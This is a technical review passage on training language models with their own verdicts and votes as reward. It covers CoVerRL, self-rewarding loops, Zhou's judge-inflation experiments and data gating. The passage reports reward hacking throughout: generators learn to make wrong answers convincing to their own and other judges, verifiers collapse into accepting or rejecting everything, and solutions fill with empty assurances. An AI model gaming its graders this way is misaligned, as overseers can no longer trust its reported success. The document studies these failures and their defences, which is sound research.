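5. GRPO trains the model on 16 of the 32 solutions and on all the verdicts and revisions. Solutions and revisions earn a reward for matching the majority answer, and verdicts earn one for matching their targets.

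The votes therefore label the verifier's training examples, and the verifier filters the votes. But the verifier is never rewarded for rejecting a majority answer, because questions whose majority answer it rejects are dropped, and the majority answers it accepts are labeled "correct". It can learn to catch common mistakes only if the signs of bad reasoning in rare answers also help it recognize bad reasoning in common ones.

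### When two noisy signals can correct each other

The labels the verifier trains on are noisy but informative. Suppose the majority answer is right on 70% of questions and the rarest answer on 5%. Then 93% of the right solutions in the verifier's training data are labeled "correct", compared with 24% of the wrong ones.

The verifier improves the labels only if T (here, the share of right majority answers it keeps) exceeds F (the share of wrong ones it keeps). During CoVerRL's training, the share of wrong majority answers that the verifier discarded rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of right ones it discarded stayed at about 5%. If 70% of majority answers are right, those rates would raise label accuracy to 74% early in training and 82% later.

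Majority votes and the verifier's judgments can therefore correct each other if the majority is right often enough for the verifier to learn what sound reasoning looks like, and if the verifier rejects wrong majority answers more often than right ones. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives a simpler condition for training on votes alone: voting must keep providing a verification advantage in every round.

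The verifier can help when a popular mistake is visible in the working, such as an answer that fails when substituted back into an equation, but not when the model makes the same mistake both when solving and when verifying. Suppose a question asks for the average speed of a car that drives somewhere at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. The right answer is 40 km/h, because the slow leg takes twice as long. But in 24 of its 32 solutions, the model averages the two speeds and gets 45. Six other solutions give 50, and only two give 40.

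The model then checks eight of the solutions that gave 45. It averages the speeds again and accepts seven of the solutions, so the question stays in training and 45 becomes the label. The right answer, 40, is the rarest, so training teaches the verifier to reject it. The one verdict that rejected 45 gets no reward, and the revisions it prompts are rewarded only if they return to 45. The update therefore causes joint drift, in which the generator and verifier agree more but both move further from the truth.

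Wilson and colleagues' results make such cases more worrying. Isolated errors mostly cancel out in a batch, so a verifier is most useful against errors that recur across many questions. Those are also the errors a model is most likely to repeat when it checks its own work, and a verifier from another model family may share them.

### Gains on mathematics benchmarks

CoVerRL trained three models on the MATH training questions without their answers. The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, the 2024 AIME, AMC (an easier mathematics competition) and GPQA-Diamond (a set of difficult science questions). After a first attempt, the model checks its answer and revises it if it finds a fault.

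| Model | Untrained, first attempt | Votes only, first attempt | CoVerRL, first attempt | Votes only, after revision | CoVerRL, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.4% | 33.1% | 36.9% | 33.0% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.8% | 30.0% | 33.2% | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7% | 41.1% | 43.8% | 41.1% | 45.8% |

After revision, models trained with CoVerRL scored 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than models trained on votes alone. This comparison favours CoVerRL because the other models were not trained to revise. On first attempts, the lead was 2.7 to 3.8 points.

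Label accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base rose from 75% to 88% during training, and reward accuracy stayed above 90%. Part of the gain in label accuracy comes from leaving questions out, since the filter discards doubtful labels without replacing them.

When the team removed the filter but still trained the model to check and revise, this model's average on first attempts fell from 36.9% to 34.6%. When they kept the filter but stopped training the verifier, the average fell to 33.4%, barely above the 33.1% from votes alone, so the filter helped little unless the verifier kept training. Simply discarding questions on which the model's answers showed little agreement helped only early in training, because its answers soon agreed on almost every question.

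On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging its own answers rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. But its answers also improved. By the end, 76.8% of its first attempts were right, so a verifier that accepted every answer would have scored about 77%. The gain from telling right answers from wrong ones is therefore much smaller than the 32-point rise suggests.

The AIME results are better evidence that the verifier improved. The model accepted at least 86% of its wrong answers before training and between 31% and 48% afterwards, assuming the verdicts were on first attempts like those in the benchmark scores. Its score for judging other models' solutions also rose, from 49.7 to 60.9 on a mathematics test from the RewardBench collection. The improvement did not extend to every subject. On GPQA-Diamond, the Llama model's accuracy in judging its own answers fell from 56.9% to 55.2%.

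### Using the verifier only where the vote is weak

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, from June 2026, uses the verifier more selectively. The paper reports that verification improved the labels by more than 5 points when few of the model's answers agreed, but hardly at all when agreement was moderate or high. Its method, TTRL-CoCoV, therefore treats questions differently according to the share of the 64 answers that match the majority:

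- At 60% or more, the majority answer becomes the label and also provides training examples for the verifier.
- From 40% to 60%, the majority answer becomes the label, and the verifier plays no part.
- Below 40%, the verifier checks the five most common answers eight times each. The most common answer that passes more than half its checks becomes the label. If none passes, the question is skipped.

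Easy questions train the verifier, which then supplies labels for hard ones. Unlike CoVerRL's verifier, this one can replace the majority answer with a less common one. The method also adds a small reward for solutions that look correct and are unusually long or short, to keep the model's reasoning varied.

The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 mathematics questions and tested it on six benchmarks.

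| Training | Average accuracy, one attempt | At least one of 16 attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 63.3% |
| Votes only | 32.7% | 51.3% |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5% | 70.0% |
| True answers, with GRPO | 45.6% | 70.2% |

After training on votes alone, the figure in the last column fell by 12 points. This is an example of the consensus trap, since the model could no longer find some right answers it could find before. Late in that run, only about 40% of the rewards were correct, compared with about 80% for TTRL-CoCoV.

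When the team froze the verifier, its error rate rose above 35% as the generator improved. With joint updates, it fell to what the team calls a negligible level. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy on one attempt was 9.8% with the frozen verifier and 18.2% with joint updates. The chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts was 28.8% with the frozen verifier and 47.0% with joint updates. These results agree with the frozen-verifier experiments that used known answers, although the verifier here had no known answers to learn from.

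A verifier can have a low overall error rate and still accept many wrong answers if most of the answers it sees are right. The team reports a false-positive ratio of about 0.6, even with a reward that penalized wrong acceptances more than wrong rejections. In a test without the reward for varied length, adding the verifier raised single-attempt accuracy from 8.5% to 13.5% on the 2025 AIME but lowered it from 47.1% to 45.4% on AMC.

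TTRL-CoCoV would not catch the mistake about average speed. In that example, 75% of the solutions give 45, so the method would accept the answer without checking it and use it to train the verifier. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes using evidence from an outside tool, which can overturn a popular wrong answer. A program that divided the total distance by the total time would return 40, however many solutions gave 45.

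## Self-rewarding models: training with no outside check

Self-rewarding models also learn without labels, but they don't need short answers that a program can count, as majority voting does. The model scores its own responses to any request and trains on the scores. Unlike Kimi K2 and Soft-SVeRL, this method has no labelled examples to correct the judge, so it works only as well as the model can judge its current responses.

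### Two training loops from 2024

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and a small amount of human data. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written responses and on 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, an earlier version of the model scored responses that people had already ranked, and the team kept the evaluations that agreed with the human ranking. Each later round then worked as follows:

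1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The model in training wrote four responses to each request.
3. The same model scored each response three times on a five-point scale, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The team averaged the three scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages became a preferred and a rejected response, and DPO trained the model on these pairs.

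The model trained on about 4,000 pairs in the first of these rounds and 7,000 in the second. It got no further judging examples, so any improvement in its judging was a side effect of learning to write better responses.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) argues that the loop soon stops working if nothing trains the judge. It has the same model play a third role, the meta-judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote seven responses to each request and judged each one 11 times. The meta-judge then compared pairs of judgements of the response whose scores varied most. DPO trained the model to write judgements more like the winners and less like the losers. Nobody gave this meta-judge examples of good and bad judgements, whereas DeepSeekMath-V2's meta-verifier learned from expert grades.

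The table shows both models after each round. A win means that GPT-4 judged the model's response better than GPT-4 Turbo's. The smaller model's win rates are corrected for response length, so they aren't comparable with the larger model's.

| Model | Stage | Win rate | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding, 70 billion parameters | Human data only | 9.9% | 78.7% |
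| | One round of self-reward | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| | Two rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% |
| Meta-Rewarding, 8 billion parameters | Human data only | 25.5% | 63.2% |
| | Round 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| | Round 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| | Round 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% |
| | Round 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% |

With the same length controls but no meta-judge, the smaller model reached 35.5% after four rounds, so training the judge seems to have helped.

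GPT-4 scored these gains, so they could partly reflect biases it shares with the model in training. The 70-billion-parameter model's average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and language models tend to rate long responses more highly. Yuan and colleagues also compared responses to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and found the same trend as GPT-4. But on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems with known answers, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds of self-reward. The GPT-4 win rate therefore doubled without any gain on these questions with definite answers. This small fall doesn't show that the method failed, because the training requests contained little mathematics.

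The loop also had some outside help from Anthropic's Claude 2, which compared saved versions of the model to decide when each round should stop.

The tests of the judge have a different weakness. Both teams ran them on a fixed set of responses written by people, but training relied on the judge's assessments of the model's own new responses.

The smaller model showed signs of trouble. When two judgements gave different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, a step towards the always-yes collapse that Soft-SVeRL was designed to prevent. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds. Over the last two rounds, its agreement with people fell back to the starting level while the win rate kept rising.

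### Adding a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-rewarding loop on questions with known answers but kept those answers out of training. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each GSM8K training question, then scored each one from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. Answers that scored at least 0.5 counted as accepted, and DPO trained the model to prefer accepted answers to rejected ones. Zhou used an answer key to measure accuracy on 1,319 separate test questions.

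Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72% to 94%. Accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The difference between acceptance and accuracy depends on two kinds of error. Let a be the accuracy, F the false-positive rate and M the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F of all answers. Subtracting the accuracy gives

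gap = a(1 − M) + (1 − a)F − a = (1 − a)F − aM

Accepting wrong answers widens the gap, and rejecting right ones narrows it. Before training, a was 0.209, F was 0.651 and M was 0.036. The judge was already far too generous, with a gap of 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.51. In one run after training, F was 0.906 and M was 0.035. Using the average accuracy of 0.202, the gap for that run was 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.72. The average gap over three runs was 0.74.

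These rates imply that keeping only the answers the judge accepted would have raised accuracy from 20.9% to 28.1% before training, but only from 20.2% to 21.2% after training. The verification advantage therefore fell from about 7 percentage points to 1.

Since one model played both roles, the judge might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou had a frozen copy of the original model judge the new answers. On a subset of 128 questions, the frozen copy's false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. In another run, Zhou replaced the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Acceptance hardly changed and accuracy rose by 3 points, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation.

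Inflation didn't occur in every run. When Google's Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed the same. In the other two, acceptance fell slightly. All five runs began with the same model and differed only in their random choices, so chance helped determine whether the generator found answers that the judge overrated. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but one run without inflation doesn't show that a loop is safe.

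### Why the generator had to answer without reasoning

Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of these problems with its reasoning mode on. Zhou kept its accuracy near 20% by turning that mode off and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. This produced many wrong answers that the judge could accept, without changing the questions.

The gap can't exceed 1 − a for any judge, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers. The experiments show how close training comes to that limit.

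| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K without reasoning | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K without reasoning | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, a variant of GSM8K with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is poor. With reasoning allowed, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were few wrong answers to accept.

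Low accuracy can also come from hard tasks. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs for recent competition problems with its reasoning on, then read and judge them without running them. Instead of training the model, Zhou had it choose the most convincing program from a growing number for each problem. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16. The share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

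The main experiment may still make self-reward look worse than it usually is. Even training with the answer key raised accuracy by only 3 points, so a generator that couldn't reason could increase its reward more by making its answers convincing than by making them correct.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a generator that could reason, Qwen3-4B-Base, on GSM8K problems. The reward was based on the probability that the same model, with its current weights, would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when training used an answer key. The base model probably had much of this ability already and needed to learn to use it.

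As they kept training, the reward continued to rise but accuracy collapsed. The model's solutions filled up with repetitions of the answer and empty assurances that it was "the only logical conclusion". Showing the judge the correct answer on just 1% of the training questions largely prevented the collapse, though this gave the loop an outside check.

### When updating the judge makes it worse

Zhou's experiment shows that answers can become more convincing to a frozen judge. When the model and its judge share weights, training on bad verdicts can also damage the judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (2026), mainly using requests that test whether a model responds safely. GPT-5 scored the responses and provided the standard for checking the model's own verdicts, so these results also depend on another language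 model's judgment.

Over three rounds, the quality of Llama-3.1-8B's responses rose from 89.9% to 92.2%, and the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 84.8% to 91.1%. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B began with almost the same response quality, 88.6%, but its verdicts were only 71.8% accurate. Its response quality fell to 45.4% and its verdict accuracy to 44.4%.

To test whether poor verdicts could cause such a fall, the team reversed some of the larger model's verdicts. Quality barely changed over three rounds when about 81% of the verdicts were correct at the start, but it fell by 13 points when 72% were correct. The range of accuracy at which quality fell was different for the smaller model, so these figures don't give a general threshold.

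The team then separated the harm done by wrong verdicts from the harm done by updating the judge. They started two runs with the same first update, based on verdicts that were 72% correct. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points in the run where the judge kept changing with the generator, and by 0.1 points in the run where the judge was frozen.

This seems to conflict with PRIME and CoVerRL, where an updated verifier did better than a frozen one. The results probably differ because those verifiers learned from known answers or majority votes. In a purely self-rewarding loop, the judge changes as a result of its own verdicts, so its mistakes can make later verdicts less accurate.

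One attempt to limit the damage, *CREAM* (2024), gives less weight to response pairs that the current model and the previous round's model rank differently. But two versions of one model can make the same mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that changing only the training prompts could make CREAM collapse too.

Their remedy limits how far training on responses can change the judge. Before each round, they find which changes to the weights would most affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers. They then halve the part of each update that goes in those directions. With this restriction, the 3-billion-parameter model's quality ended at 84.4% instead of 45.4%. This prevented most of the damage, but quality was still lower than before training.

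### Judges from other families accept the same errors

If a model can't reliably judge itself, a developer might use models from other companies as judges. Zhou tested this by having other models judge Qwen3-4B's wrong answers from before and after self-training. None of these judges was used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in one run.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
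|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The model had learned to convince judges that were not used in its training. Requiring all three model families to agree gave almost no protection, since together they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 57% for Llama alone. Over three runs, the group accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

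If the three judges had made their errors independently, they would all have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. Most of the group's failure therefore came from each judge's own leniency, and the overlap between their errors added 8 points. The overlap mattered more before training, when the rate would have been 24% with independent errors but was actually 44%.

Zhou explains the overlap by assuming that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of the wrong answers look convincing and each judge accepts 90% of them, while the other half look doubtful and each judge accepts 20%. Each judge then accepts 55% of wrong answers, and if their errors were independent, 17% would get past all three judges. But the convincing answers get past all three 73% of the time, so 37% of all wrong answers do. If training makes every wrong answer convincing,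 that share rises to 73%. Other ways of combining the votes have the same problem, as long as an extra vote to accept never causes a rejection.

When a generator was trained with a reward only if all three judges accepted its answer, the share of its wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of those wrong answers to 85%. Rentschler and Roberts also tried averaging four judges, and accuracy still collapsed late in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on a Google DeepMind alignment blog, describes a different approach, in which two models argue against each other in front of the judge.

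A formula from Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps to explain why a varied group of judges can still be weak. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors on those claims have a correlation of 0.36. Then 9.8% of false claims pass both judges. Choosing a second judge from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the share to 8.2%. If the second judge instead accepts only 10% of false claims and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share falls to 6.3%.

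The correlations in this example are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who read verdicts from the models' internal activity and compared pairs within a family with pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another way of reading the activity, the share was slightly higher across families than within them. A more accurate second judge is therefore usually a better choice than one that merely comes from a different company.

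However, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The team calculates that the three models provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges would.

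Adding weaker open models to a group of three leading ones brought in more independent evidence but lowered the accuracy of the group's majority vote from 93.3% to 91.5%. Nobody was training a generator against these judges, so the figures cover only their ordinary mistakes, not errors a generator might learn to exploit.

### Answering before judging

Zhou also tried telling the judge to solve each problem itself before scoring, and to reject the answer when unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write out its own answer first and the generator's answer passed only if it matched. This worked even though the judge could still see the generator's answer.

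Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. The generator adds the percentages, takes off 35% and answers $52. Its working is short and its multiplication is right, so a judge that only reads the solution may well accept it. A judge that first has to write its own answer gets $80 × 0.75 × 0.9 = $54, which doesn't match the generator's $52.

This judge can accept a wrong answer only by arriving at the same wrong answer itself. If it does so without being influenced by the generator's answer, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate:

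F ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy at solving)

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so the limit is 7%. The actual rate can be much lower, because two models that both get a problem wrong often give different answers. The formula can also be used to test whether a judge works independently. A judge told to solve the problems itself, and able to solve 93% of them, shouldn't have accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Its verdicts must have depended on the answer it was shown, an effect known as anchoring.

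Other research supports changing the procedure instead of the instructions. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of an AI system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites a finding that telling a model to ignore a suggested number doesn't remove the number's effect. The paper therefore changes the system's structure rather than the prompt.

Anchoring may not explain the whole improvement. The ordinary judge was also instructed to solve the problem independently, but its reply format put the score before the explanation, so it may have chosen a score before working anything out. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the model that solved the problems for comparison could use 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. Some of the improvement could therefore come from having room to do the calculation.

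The figures of 71.9% and 1.2% come from only 128 questions, so the 1.2% is probably a single mistake. In a larger test on all 1,319 questions, the judge could not see the generator's answer at all. It accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after self-training.

Zhou then used this hidden-answer procedure as the training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. With Gemma as the generator and Qwen3-4B as the solver, the acceptance rate stayed almost equal to accuracy in all three runs.

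Accuracy didn't rise in either experiment. The generator still had to answer without reasoning, and even the true answer key had helped it very little. The results show that this reward can prevent inflation, but not that it can train a better model.

### When the judge can't solve the problem

The protection depends on a judge that can solve the problem. In the main experiment, the judge's own answers were in effect an answer key that was right 93% of the time, while the generator was right only 20% of the time because Zhou had switched off its reasoning. A model working at the limit of its ability has no such advantage when it judges itself. If it can solve only 20% of the problems in either role, then under the formula it could accept up to 80% of its wrong answers.

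How many wrong answers the model would accept depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as generator and judge. If the judge also adds the two discounts on the coat, it gets $52 too and accepts the answer. Hiding the generator's answer from the judge doesn't prevent this.

The programming experiment used weaker judges. When Qwen3-1.7B had to write its own solution before choosing among 16 programs, the gap between the acceptance rate and the true success rate grew from 0.59 to 0.64. For Qwen3-8B, the gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.23. Qwen3-14B did no better than Qwen3-8B.

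A judge that relies on its own answer can also reject good work. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without access to the source material flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. The judge seems to have used the question to produce its own answer, which it then treated as correct. Such a judge would penalize a generator for correct answers that differ from the judge's own.

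The method also needs answers that software can compare exactly, such as numbers. Two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge has to decide whether the generator's program is as good as its own, and it can be misled again. This may be why a sizeable gap remained even for the larger judges.

Two good essays are even less likely to match. For open-ended tasks, Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a list of criteria or to executable tests, but leaves this for future work. Soft-SVeRL uses similar checklists, which didn't prevent collapse on their own. A checklist fixes the questions in advance, but the judge still has to read the response to answer them.

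## What the outside checks have in common and where they fail

The eight cases draw on anchors as different as the rules of Go and the grades of mathematicians, but their failures are much alike.

| Case | Anchor | Role it trains directly | Shared parameters | Failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Game results | Verifier | Yes, with two output heads | Confident errors where self-play rarely goes (seen in KataGo) | Training on those positions, which only partly worked |
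| RL Tango | Answer key | Both | No | Verifier rejects everything | Extra weight for the rarer kind of solution |
| CURE | Trusted tests | Both | Yes | A simple reward favours tests that are too easy | Reward for catching wrong programs |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Expert grades | Verifier | No, but each starts as a copy of the other | Verifier can invent faults | Meta-verification |
| Self-Trained Verification | Reference solutions and answer key | Verifier (references), both (key) | No | Untrained verifier accepts wrong revisions | Imitating a copy that sees the reference |
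| Soft-SVeRL | Labelled verdicts | Verifier | Yes | Verifier accepts everything | Labels, recent responses and a penalty on "yes" votes |
| CoVerRL | Majority vote, supplied by the generator | Both | Yes | Popular wrong answers reinforce themselves | Verifier filters the votes |
| Self-rewarding models | None | Neither | Yes | Answers become convincing without becoming correct | Judge must answer first |

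In each failure, one role can easily earn its reward without doing its job. *RL Tango*'s verifier could reject everything, Soft-SVeRL's could accept everything, and DeepSeek's could report faults that didn't exist. The generator in *V1* could write empty programs that were easy to judge, and under majority voting a model can earn its reward by repeatedly giving the same answer, even a wrong one. KataGo's blind spot also fits the pattern, since its value output could predict self-play results well without judging rings correctly.

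*CoVerRL* reports another shortcut. When the team switched off the model's reasoning mode, its verdicts shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost nothing within 100 training steps. The verifier only declared each answer correct or wrong, and it was less accurate than the version that reasoned.

Some of the repairs work for the same mathematical reason. If right and wrong outputs count equally, a verifier's average reward for correct verdicts is

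½T + ½(1 − F) = ½ + ½(T − F)

If correct and incorrect answers count equally in the verifier's reward, accepting everything and rejecting everything both score ½, the same as guessing. The verifier can score higher only by increasing T − F, the difference that determines whether its verdicts help the generator. CoVerRL achieves this balance by using equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and RL Tango's weights partly achieve it. But balancing can't reveal when a verifier rightly rejects an answer for a fault it made up, and it doesn't help if the labels are wrong.

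### Four properties of an anchor

How well an anchor prevents these shortcuts depends on how accurate it is, how much of the current generator's output it covers, how much each label costs, and whether training can influence it.

| Case | Accuracy | Coverage | Cost per label | Can training change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Exact for the game played | Positions that self-play reaches | Computation only | No |
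| RL Tango | Exact for final answers, no information on steps | All sampled solutions | Near zero once the key exists | No |
| CURE | Limited by gaps in the tests | All sampled programs | Near zero once the tests exist | No |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | High but fallible | A sample of proofs, and no new ones in the last two rounds | High | Not the expert grades, but the automatic labels that replaced them |
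| Self-Trained Verification | High for the references, lower for the model's reading of them | All attempts at solved problems | Near zero once solutions exist | Not the references or the key |
| Soft-SVeRL | High | A fixed set of responses | Low, because the labels are reusable | Not the labels, but the votes on recent responses |
| CoVerRL | About 75% at first | All questions | 32 sampled answers | Yes |
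| Self-rewarding models | No anchor | None | None | The model's verdicts change with it |

A check's accuracy matters most when its errors follow a pattern that training can find. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, 150 steps of training on an exact reward raised the true score on new test cases from 0.73 to 0.87. Training against one over-accepting verifier lowered the true score to 0.67, while the score from that verifier reached 0.94. The model had learned to explain decisions by citing too many features, in one case eight when only three mattered. Even an exact reward can be too coarse to help. When only the outcome was rewarded, 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

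A better judge narrows this gap but doesn't close it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on medical and scientific questions with two different judges. One judge agreed with a stronger reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the other on 92%. The generators exploited the better judge less, but throughout training the panel still rejected some of the criteria that judge had newly credited.

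The outside checks have to cover the kinds of responses the generator produces as it changes. Dash and colleagues argue that when one model both generates and judges responses, it is most likely to overrate the ones it produces most easily, which is why Soft-SVeRL also trains the judge on recent responses.

Developers can afford only a limited number of labels, and even when labeling an output is free, producing the output may be expensive. Scoring a game's final position from the rules takes almost no computing, but Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialized processors to play AlphaZero's games and only 64 to train its networks.

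Attempts to make labels easier to obtain often also make them easier for training to influence. DeepSeek replaced expert grades with labels from its own verifier, and CoVerRL replaced an answer key with the generator's votes. Both substitutes can easily label every new output, but their errors can change along with the model's errors. In RL Tango, by contrast, the answer key still gave the generator correct grades even when the verifier collapsed.

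### Survive or Collapse: filtering the data or correcting the reward

Developers can use an anchor to decide which examples enter training (data gating) or what reward the model earns on them (reward grounding). In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in a model that sets its own problems.

The team used Qwen3-4B-Base in two roles. As proposer, it wrote a short Python program and an input. As solver, it predicted what the program would print. The experiment varied three things:

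- With the gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything in the right format entered.
- A grounded solver earned 1 for matching the program's real output. An ungrounded solver earned the share of its 16 answers that agreed with the one being scored, so if 12 agreed, each of those earned 0.75 whether or not it was right.
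- The proposer earned more when the solver failed. A grounded proposer's reward compared the solver's answers with the real output, and an ungrounded one's compared them with the output the proposer itself had claimed.

The team repeated the experiment in a toy language with 15 operations, where every valid program returns a single whole number. The table shows the final accuracy on separate test problems. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the toy language.

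| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, every run with the gate improved and every run without it collapsed. Stability required the gate but not a grounded reward.

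The collapses had two causes. An ungrounded solver learned to give the same answer in all 16 attempts, which earned full reward even when the answer was wrong. Without the gate, the gap between its reward and its accuracy grew to almost 1 within about 200 steps. A grounded solver failed because the proposer filled the pool with programs that had no single correct output. For example, a program that prints a set of ten words as a list may order them differently each time it runs, so the solver can match the recorded output only by luck.

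The toy language can't produce such programs, and the grounded solvers there stayed near their starting accuracy without the gate. So the gate isn't always necessary for stability. The solver needed questions with definite answers, which the toy language supplied by design.

Pu and colleagues also found what they call the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the gate off and an ungrounded solver, the Python run collapsed faster when the proposer was grounded. They attribute this to the grounded proposer writing cleaner programs, on which the solver can more easily settle on a shared wrong answer. The proposer's reward may also contribute, because it favours questions the solver actually gets wrong, and the agreement reward then reinforces those wrong answers. The evidence for the paradox is thin, because it comes from comparing how fast two runs collapsed when both ended near zero. In the toy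 language, the run with the grounded proposer finished with the higher accuracy.

Next, the team let some of the failing programs through the gate, with both roles ungrounded. Letting in 5% barely changed test accuracy, but the difference between reward and accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 65% when 20% of the failing programs got through, but it fell to 0.4% when 40% did. A gate that admits every valid program and 40% of the invalid ones has a T − F of 0.6, which would be well above zero in Rad and colleagues' model of training on fixed questions. In self-play, the invalid programs that get through also change what the proposer writes next.

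A strict gate also has a drawback. Late in training, fewer than 1% of proposed programs entered the pool, and the solver stopped improving. Loosening the gate didn't help. A run that switched to a 5% leak after 150 steps had fallen to 48% by step 500, compared with 69% for the strict gate. But a run with a 5% leak from the start did much better than the one that switched, so results may vary widely between runs by chance.

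### From setting problems to judging answers

These results apply only partly to models that judge their own answers. The gate in *Survive or Collapse* checks that a question has a definite answer, but it doesn't check the solver's attempt. In most of the eight cases, people wrote the questions, which had therefore in effect already passed such a gate.

Passing the gate did not make those systems safe. CoVerRL trained on well-posed mathematics questions, and majority voting still rewarded more and more wrong answers. He et al. saw agreement rewards collapse after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable settings. Pu's runs lasted at most 700 steps, so a strict gate may have only delayed the collapse of the ungrounded solvers.

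Grounding the reward mattered more when the questions were fixed. When Zhou replaced a self-rewarding model's verdicts with an answer key, the gap between acceptance and accuracy stopped growing. Together, the two experiments suggest that something outside the model has to check every choice it can exploit, including which questions it writes and what grades it gives.

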